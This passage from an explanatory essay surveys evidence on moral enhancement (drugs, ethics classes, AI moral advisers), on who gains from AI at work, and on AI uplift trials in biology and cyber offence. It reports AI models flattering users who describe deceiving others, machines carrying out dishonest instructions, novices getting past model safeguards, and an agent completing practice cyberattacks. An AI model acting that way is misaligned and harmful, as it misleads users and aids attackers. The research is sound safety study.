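By contrast, *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, by Kroll and colleagues, found no meaningful effect among 532 people, including 321 from the 2020 study. It also found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were initially. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because Fehr's team recruited only men with low trust and so had a better chance of detecting an effect confined to them.

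Even if the Zurich result holds up, trust is a doubtful virtue. The kind woman who collected money for a fraudster's charity was already too trusting. Persson and Savulescu mention experiments in which people on oxytocin were more willing to save a group by sacrificing someone of another race than someone of their own. If that finding is right, the hormone may strengthen the partiality they hope to overcome. They concluded in 2017 that research on moral bioenhancement was still at a very early stage, and later trials of oxytocin have done little to change that.

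### Psychedelics

Drugs such as psilocybin and LSD interest some philosophers because they might change a person's whole outlook, whereas citalopram and oxytocin seem to strengthen or weaken particular feelings. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, list reports of greater patience, compassion and mental flexibility. One theory is that the drugs temporarily loosen the brain's usual patterns of connection, which lets some users escape harmful habits of thought. But people who take a drug seeking insight may be poor judges of whether they gained it.

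A controlled experiment published in 2017 was less encouraging. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers psilocybin and a placebo on different days. Psilocybin increased their emotional empathy while the drug was active but did not change their answers to moral dilemmas.

Streicher and colleagues also note that psychedelics can make people more suggestible, and so more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, gave its followers LSD, which evidently did not make them oppose mass murder. A psychedelic's effect on someone's values may depend a good deal on who is with them when they take it.

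### Ethics classes

In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu judge that traditional moral education is probably not enough to remove the danger. They regard altruism and the sense of justice as biologically based, so they expect biomedical treatment to work on them. Part of their evidence is that women are on average more altruistic than men. This evidence is not very strong, since people also bring up girls and boys differently.

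Few researchers have measured what ethics students do after class. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, which they intended as the first controlled study of ordinary ethics teaching to measure real behaviour outside a laboratory. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion.

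The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%. In the other group it stayed at 52%.

In one way this is better evidence than the drug trials provide, because the students were buying their own lunches rather than playing a researcher's game. It is also evidence that argument can change conduct, as Harris would expect. But somebody who sees nothing wrong with eating meat wouldn't call the change an improvement. The receipts also can't show whether the students became more honest or generous, or just lost their taste for burgers.

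The size of the effect, a drop of about 13% (from 52% to 45%), gives some idea of how fast teaching could work. If capability grew tenfold, each person's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to fall to a tenth of what it was, which would take about sixteen drops of this size in a row. Teaching is unlikely to keep working at that rate, since the students who are easiest to persuade presumably change first. There is also little reason to think that a class would affect a person's willingness to commit mass murder in the way it affects their choice of lunch.

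### Three designs for a moral adviser

An AI adviser could be available whenever a decision comes up, unlike a seminar, which lasts an hour. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) sorts proposals for such advisers into three types. Suppose a man wants to move his elderly mother into a nursing home so that he can sell her house, but she wants to stay.

An adviser of the first type decides for him. It considers the facts and tells him that she should stay, and he obeys. To do this it needs a moral theory, which its designers have to choose even though people disagree about which one is right.

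The second type applies the user's own values. If the man says that family comes first, it might point out that selling the house over his mother's objections fits badly with that. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser like this. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues worry that it could become an echo chamber. If the man sincerely believes that the old should make way for the young, the adviser will help him sell the house with a clear conscience. Designers could forbid the worst principles, such as causing as much suffering as possible, but they would then be deciding which morality is acceptable, which this design was supposed to avoid.

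The third type, which Lara and Deckers modelled on Socrates, asks the man questions, such as what his mother fears about the nursing home and whether he would want his own son to decide in the same way. He still makes up his own mind, but he has to think about her first.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, prefer the Socratic design. They compare telling a friend that it is raining, so that she has to take your word for it, with pointing at the window so that she sees for herself. A man who only obeys his adviser keeps his old motives, and he will go back to his old behavior if the service shuts down. If a question has made him see his mother's point of view, he can keep that understanding without the adviser. It doesn't matter whether the AI believes what it writes, since a remark can set someone thinking even if the speaker was joking.

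Landes and colleagues also worry about deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability through lack of practice. People who constantly use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way, and people who hand over their moral decisions might similarly get worse at making them. This fear is reasonable, but the evidence is about navigation. Most people make small moral decisions all day and would hardly consult a machine about each one. And if a man has very poor judgement, his family may be better off if he follows a good adviser than if he practises making decisions himself.

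Berber assesses the three types by whether they work, whether they respect the user's autonomy, and how they affect the user's moral skills. She concludes that none satisfies every test and recommends developing a variety of tools for different weaknesses. She calls all the proposals speculative because she knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement.

But people already ask general-purpose chatbots for moral advice. Galatolo and colleagues cite studies in which people rated language models' moral answers as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. Galatolo's team thought researchers had paid too little attention to how models reach such answers, so they built a test of the models' reasoning.

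In their framework, the model receives a description of a dilemma and works out what the person could do and what would probably follow from each choice. It then turns an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a rule for that situation and checks those consequences against the rule. In the mother's case, it might turn loyalty into a rule against selling her house behind her back. The openly available models they tested varied considerably. A persistent weakness was abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation when the facts don't settle the matter.

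AI models have improved a great deal since then, so they could probably do the job better now. But even a perfect score would only show that the model reasons well. To find out whether it makes people better, researchers would have to track how its users treat others.

### How AI can make conduct worse

Two teams have run experiments on AI users, and both found ways in which AI made people behave worse. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025), people could earn more money by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when a machine did the reporting and they only had to set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

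In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who set goals for a machine could ask for profit and leave the details to it, without ever telling it to lie. When people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, the machines were far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest ones. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

The people in this experiment presumably had much the same values whether they used the machine or not. The machine let them cheat without feeling like cheats, similar to the case of the employee with the forged receipts. The class on the ethics of meat changed students' purchases by 7 percentage points, while letting people set a goal for a machine instead of reporting the rolls themselves lowered honesty by more than 75 percentage points. Lying about a die is very different from buying lunch, so the figures are only a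 rough guide, but they suggest that a new tool can worsen behaviour far faster than teaching improves it.

The experiment also suggests a way to reduce cheating that is easier than improving people's values. People cheated less when they had to spell out exactly what the machine should report. A company that sells an AI agent for filing expenses could require its customers to do the same.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first released in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Participants who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing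 to repair the relationship.

This measured what people said they were willing to do, and some of them may have apologised a week later anyway. A less flattering model would avoid the harm but might not make people any kinder than they would have been without AI.

The same people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. That casts doubt on the studies in which people found AI's moral advice thoughtful, since they may have liked it partly because it agreed with them. It is also a problem for the Socratic adviser, which has to compete with flattering models. The man with the elderly mother can choose between a model that asks why he is in such a hurry to sell and one that tells him he has been a devoted son, and the company that offers the second will probably keep more customers.

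### The people least likely to volunteer

Even if one of these methods worked well on ordinary people, the few whom Persson and Savulescu fear would still have to take the drug, attend the class or talk to the adviser. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes a writer who says that bio-engineered virtue "seems unlikely to find a willing public", and Kudlek also doubts that people would volunteer on a massive scale. A would-be attacker has even less reason to volunteer than most people, because he would be agreeing to lose his desire to attack.

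The treatment might not work on someone who would release a virus, even if he took it. Persson and Savulescu report that neither therapy nor reasoning has made psychopaths care more about others. They hope biomedical means will do better, but citalopram looks like a poor candidate. It hardly affected people with little empathy, and it changed participants' opinions only about vivid harm at close range. Releasing a virus doesn't require touching the victims, so it is more like flipping the switch in the trolley problem than pushing the man off the bridge.

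Other attackers have plenty of empathy, but only for their own side. A drug that strengthened it might make such a man more determined to avenge the people he thinks he is fighting for. He needs to change his mind about who deserves to suffer, and of these methods, only the ethics class has some evidence of changing people's moral opinions in a way that affects what they do. In the meat study, 43% of the students who had discussed the subject agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29% of the others. More than half of those who had discussed it still did not agree, even though they were attending a philosophy course.

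Kudlek mentions that moral bioenhancement could be given widely to children, as vaccines are. If a safe treatment existed and parents or governments were willing to impose it, this would reach future attackers before they had any plans to protect. But it would be very slow. A child treated at birth in 2027 would turn twenty in 2047, and until then nearly all adults with access to powerful AI would be untreated.

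Kudlek also records the worry that if only well-meaning people volunteer to have their values improved, they may become easier to exploit. For example, a laboratory manager who takes something that makes her more trusting might approve an equipment order she would once have questioned.

Better values in other people could still help stop an attacker whose own values haven't improved. Suppose he needs four accomplices, and better upbringing or better laws have given each of them a 10% chance of losing heart and going to the police. If they decide independently, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of them will. But this protection disappears if an AI model can do the accomplices' work.

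## Who gains most from AI in ordinary work

An AI model that can replace an attacker's four accomplices can also replace an expert's assistants, and it matters who gains more. If novices gain most, more people become skilled enough to do serious harm, which increases the number of capable people in the earlier arithmetic. If experts gain most, that number may hardly change, but people who already have power get further ahead of anyone who might restrain them.

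Researchers have mostly measured these gains in ordinary jobs such as customer support and writing software, where they can safely study thousands of people. The pattern may differ in biology and computer security, but ordinary work gives a first idea of how AI help combines with a person's own skill.

### Absolute and relative gain

A person's absolute gain is her score with AI minus her score without it. Her relative gain is that difference as a percentage of her score without it. The two measures can rank people differently, as with the vaccine researcher and the attacker. As a made-up example, suppose three people take a test of laboratory skill scored out of 100.

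| Person | Score without AI | Score with AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 25 | 15 points | 150% |
| Technician | 40 | 70 | 30 points | 75% |
| Expert | 80 | 100 | 20 points | 25% |

The expert used to score eight times as much as the novice and now scores four times as much, but her lead has grown from 70 points to 75. Whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between them depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in points.

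If a harmful project requires a score of 60, AI has made only the technician capable of it. The novice still fails, and the expert could have done it without AI. A test can also understate an expert's gain, because nobody can score more than 100.

Most workplace studies report gains as percentages, which makes the same absolute gain look larger for people who start low. A support agent who solves 1.5 problems an hour has to improve by 34% to solve about half a problem more each hour, while a colleague who solves three has to improve by only 17%.

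### The first studies

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a trial in which about 450 college-educated professionals did writing tasks such as press releases, and a random selection of them could use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and their writing was 18% higher in quality, with the weaker writers gaining most. If writing an appeal for a fake charity is much like writing a press release, AI probably helps fraudsters who write badly more than those who write well.

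*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A 2023 version of the study suggested that the AI had spread the best workers' habits to the newest ones, so the best workers had little to learn from it.

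Imas reviewed studies up to March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and found that most showed less skilled people gaining most. One of the notable exceptions was a study of 640 small business owners in Kenya. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of them an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no significant difference to average revenue or profit. But businesses that were doing well at the start seemed to do about 15% better with it, and those that were doing badly did 8% to 10% worse.

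The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Harvard D3, weaker businesses tended to follow generic suggestions that could cut into their margins or add costs. Stronger ones adapted the advice to their circumstances. One owner planned backup power for blackouts, and another started stocking gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

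Experts don't always gain either. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, so people's own estimates of their gains deserve little trust.

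METR (2026) has since tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for 47 new recruits was 4% less. METR thinks these estimates of the time saved are probably too low, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

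The gains seem to have varied even among these experienced people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimated a saving of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer who benefited most.

### Trials published in 2026

The clearest comparison between more and less educated people comes from Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to study several sources of information, work out what had gone wrong and propose a solution. Some could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

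Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which narrowed the gap to 0.14. These are absolute gains, so the gap didn't narrow only in percentage terms. On this task, less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

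Less educated people lost most of their advantage when they no longer had the assistant. In a follow-up exercise without AI, those who had used it earlier were only about 0.17 standard deviations ahead of similar people who had not. A provider that closed their accounts would therefore remove most of their gain.

Two other experiments found the same levelling. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people with more negotiating experience prepared better for a negotiation when they worked alone, but experience made no detectable difference when they had AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, which edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples.

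Students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot when both groups used the agent, but they understood it less well. Nearly everyone who used the agent scored highly, so the task may have been too easy to show what the better students could do with it.

The pattern is less consistent in larger projects. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at their employer, Microsoft, between January and April 2026. Engineers who took up coding agents completed about 24% more changes to the company's software than they otherwise would have. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more than people in the middle. This was not a randomised trial, and the number of changes doesn't show how valuable they were, but the results suggest that novices and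 experts can both gain more than those in between.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time for users of intermediate skill or better. Novices were also several times as likely to give up when something went wrong. The relevant skill was knowledge of the problem rather than programming, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without being able to write the code.

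Anthropic's figures have two weaknesses. A model judged each user's expertise from the same conversation that showed whether the work succeeded, so a session that went badly may have made its user look less expert. The figures also cover only people who had the agent, so they don't measure how much it helped. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time with the agent may have gained a great deal if he could have done none of the work alone.

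In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an AI agent did not help robotics engineers at work complete more tasks or finish faster. A major reason was their inexperience with agents, and the code they wrote with the agent improved from the first day of testing to the second.

These trials are recent, but most used older tools. The Argentine and student experiments both used GPT-4.1, and the Microsoft study ended in April 2026. The trials still suggest that AI brings novices close to experts on short, clearly defined tasks, and that people need some knowledge of the subject on longer projects. In Anthropic's data they don't need much, since users of intermediate skill did almost as well as experts. People like the technician in the table may therefore deserve the most attention.

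### Missing skill and good judgement

Advice from an AI model helped weaker support agents but hurt weaker Kenyan shopkeepers. *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation. In studies where AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users, it either supplied expertise that the weaker users lacked or did work it was reliably good at. Where AI widened the gap or did harm, users had to decide for themselves how much of its output to accept.

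This fits the customer-support study well. The company had trained its assistant on the conversations of its most successful agents, so a new employee could follow the suggestions and usually be right. The shopkeepers got both good and bad ideas and needed business sense to tell them apart. AI can replace a missing skill, such as writing a clear email, but people benefit more from its advice when they can judge it.

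AI can improve the same person's work on one task and worsen it on another. In a 2023 experiment that Imas describes, consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked faster and better with GPT-4 on tasks that suited it. On a task beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that sounded confident.

Judging AI output may be a skill of its own. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. People's ability to question the model, filter its answers and check them predicted how much they gained from AI, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Those who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving everyone a map of the main concepts made the results more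 equal, which suggests that novices can borrow some of this judgement too.

As models make fewer mistakes, users should need less judgement to avoid them, which would help novices most. But people also use better models for harder and vaguer work, where judgement matters more. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers may rise at some stages and fall at others as AI improves.

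### When an agent does the whole job

Most of these studies measured people working with AI, but an agent can now do some jobs from start to finish, and its user only has to request the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, including architectural plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent receives the written brief and the necessary files, and its score is the share of projects in which human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

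When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 the following summer. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

Novices seem to gain more than experts from using AI on projects such as drawing up a building plan. An architect who has AI do the drawing saves a day or two of work she could have done herself, while someone who can't draw gets a plan he couldn't have produced.

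But a novice would face harder conditions in practice than those in the index. The professional who did the original work also supplied the brief, so someone with the relevant skill had already decided what to ask for. The judges could also compare the agent's work with a good human version. A novice who orders an architectural plan from Fable 5.2 has about a 41% chance of getting one as good as a professional's, and if he can't read plans, he may not be able to tell whether it is that good. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent could take over a whole occupation.

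People who delegate can also pay for more attempts. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for every million tokens (pieces of text) it reads and $40 for every million it writes. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a project takes five million tokens of reading and one million of writing, and so costs $80. If 41.3% of attempts succeed, a customer pays about $194 on average for each good result, close to the freelancer's $200. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cost more and scored 17.9%, the average is $559.

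The price of a competent piece of work is falling quickly, so people with little to spend can afford one. But a rich customer can still order a hundred at once and pay an expert to pick out the good ones. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a press report about one Meta employee whose use of AI over 30 days could have cost the company more than $1.4 million.

How much people gain also depends on the quality of their AI agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with no human involvement once bargaining began. In two versions of the market, the company randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The same item sold for $2.68 more when the stronger model was the seller and $2.45 less when it was the buyer. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as no less fair,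 and 11 of the 28 who had tried both models ranked their results with the weaker one higher.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) suggests that the user's skill still matters when agents bargain. In that experiment people wrote the instructions for their own agents, and the results were at least as unequal as when humans bargained face to face. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information or code that agents shared. In *Project Deal*, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. This may be because Claude interviewed the participants and turned their answers into instructions, so nobody had to be good at writing them. If so, developers can reduce the advantage of skilled users by having the agent ask better questions.

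Full delegation thus seems to make technical skill less important, though people still need to know what to ask for and how to recognise a good result. Their goals matter more, because lack of skill stops fewer people from pursuing them. The charity fraudster, for example, can have an agent write all his false accounts, unless it refuses.

### Who gets the best agents

The people who would gain most from AI are often not the ones who use it most. According to Imas, use is concentrated among middle- and higher-wage office workers, and in one survey managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas imagines giving the same tool to a customer-support agent in Manila, who becomes 35% more productive, and a senior developer in San Francisco, who barely notices a difference. At Microsoft, the most junior engineers were somewhat less likely than mid-level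 ones to try a new AI agent, although junior engineers who used such tools gained more from them.

AI that narrows gaps when everyone uses it can widen them when only some people do. In the Argentine experiment, the gap between the education groups fell from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14 when both had AI. If only the more educated group had used it, the gap would have grown to 1.38. A halt that applied to everyone would bring the gap back to 0.55, so less educated people would lose the most from it.

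Prices exclude people in poor countries more than people in rich ones. The Argentine minimum wage was worth about $1.16 an hour in late 2025. Someone earning that would have to work 69 hours to pay for one $80 attempt by an agent, while someone earning $20 an hour would have to work four. Governments can also exclude people by nationality, as the American order to Anthropic did.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that unequal access to agents creates new differences in power, because a person with many good agents can delegate complex work on a large scale and compete against people whose agents are worse. *Project Deal* is a small example of this kind of competition. A few dollars on a second-hand bicycle hardly matter, but the same advantage in every contract a company signs could matter a great deal, particularly if the other side never notices.

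People who work at AI companies have the best access to AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that the code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate. If it is roughly right, some of the most skilled people in the field are gaining far more than the programmers in METR's trials did, and they are using the gain to build stronger models.

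AI can therefore both spread competence and concentrate power. More people can produce adequate work, while those with expertise, money and early access can produce much more of it. Unequal access does little to keep AI away from people with bad intentions, since neither a high income nor a job at a technology company is evidence of good character. For example, a vaccine researcher in a poor country may be unable to afford an AI agent that a rich person with a grudge can run all night.

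## Who gains most from AI in attack and defence

An AI agent makes a rich man with a grudge more dangerous only if it gives him an ability he didn't already have. Even then, the people he wants to hurt may have AI of their own. Researchers have mostly looked for such new abilities in biology and computer security, where one attacker could harm many people.

### How a biology trial works

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that needs some of the same knowledge or skill, such as writing a plan, answering hard questions about viruses or doing laboratory work with a harmless virus. They randomly assign each volunteer to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. This should make the two groups similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The people who score the work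 don't know which group produced it.

Many of these trials use models with their safeguards switched off, because the researchers want to know the most a model could help an attacker. A large gain in such a trial is a good reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from the public version, which might refuse to help.

### Trials of written plans

The first trials found little benefit to attackers from AI. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts did not find the AI-assisted plans significantly more viable. With so few teams, though, RAND's study could have missed a fairly large effect.

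OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions, so the students may have gained less because their version was more likely to refuse, rather than because they had less expertise.

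By 2025 the effect was clearer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who could use Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Gupta and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 times the control group's score for the stronger of two Claude models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only 8 to 10 people per group, so a few unusually able volunteers could have changed the result considerably. Anthropic released its strongest model of the time with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

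Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, then ran a far larger trial. They had 527 people without specialist knowledge plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used AI from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. The researchers called a gain material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. AI made no material difference to the biological plans. Only the radiological plans showed a material gain, and it was no longer material after the model had further training.

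The experts judged the model's biology instruction to be as good as an experienced teacher's in 19% of cases. A model can therefore give expert answers and still add little to what people find with a search engine. But "no material uplift" means only that the gain didn't pass a fairly strict test. Nobody carried out the plans either, so the experts had to guess whether they would have worked.

By late 2026, one trial used another AI model as the baseline instead of the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this small trial, which tested whether the company's new model helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. As noted earlier, comparing one model only with another can hide how much the total uplift has grown.

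### Novices at the computer and at the bench

Two studies from 2026 gave novices AI models from mid-2025 and got very different results. One tested the novices on computer-based problems, and the other tested them in a real laboratory.

| What the novices did | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered computer-based biology problems correctly | about 5% | over 17% |
| Completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
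| Grew cells successfully in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The computer-based figures come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited 57 novices, some with a background in subjects like philosophy and others who could program, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Their headline result is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a right answer. The share of answers that were right was about three and a half times as high with AI.

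Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also tried, though the comparison favoured the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that many novices contributed little and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. On one problem, the researchers gave novices with and without AI the most relevant scientific paper, and AI then made no significant difference, so AI may help novices partly by finding the right thing to read.

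The laboratory trial was larger and much harder to run. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work four hours a day for eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Their tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

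Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. If two more people with AI had finished, AI would have appeared to help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

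People with AI got further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that kind of head start into a finished product, or might get stuck at the same place as everyone else.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

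Bad advice from the AI was also to blame. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and conversations. They found that only 29 people with AI had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked for one task, and 41% of those succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen suitable materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made the problem look like a lack of hands-on skill. Choosing materials required no hands-on work, so the AI could in principle have solved that problem, but it often got it wrong.

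This makes the trial less reassuring than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If poor advice held the novices back in 2025, better models may remove that obstacle, while a lack of manual skill would take longer to overcome. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop an attacker. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

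Machines may also take over some of the handwork. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with breakdowns. Turner notes that the work doesn't show a novice could do anything dangerous with it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos study, identifies the point where AI, people and equipment meet as both a likely point of failure and a place where someone could reduce the risk. For example, a company that runs automated laboratories for customers could check what they order.

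Written trials leave out laboratory work. The bench trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so it didn't test whether anyone could buy the materials unnoticed, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. Volunteers may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and other people may build tools that make the same model more useful. He adds that the volunteers were novices, and that teams of experts working on new weapons would be much harder to study.

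This leaves the most important comparison unsettled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They would resemble the technician in the earlier example, who could succeed only with AI's help. The bench trial offers a little evidence against this. Half of its volunteers came from biological fields, and prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped volunteers grow cells. But none of them was a trained laboratory worker, and the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

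### Breaking into computers

Attacking a computer doesn't require growing anything, so AI can do much more of the work. In a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, 157 people tried to break into practice systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of these gains were not statistically significant.

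Half of the people with AI had a request refused at some point. Of those, 40% had to try at least three more times, which slowed them down. Refusals can therefore delay attackers even when they don't stop them.

The RAND trial's results were out of date a few months later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code attempt the same attacks, using models available to the public in April 2026. It completed every one in under an hour, compared with the eight hours the volunteers had been given, and for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of computer security, and the person supervising it did little more than restart programs that had frozen.

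In these attacks, a novice with an agent could do what a technically skilled person with a chatbot could not do the year before. But nobody was defending the practice systems, and a real company might notice and block an intruder.

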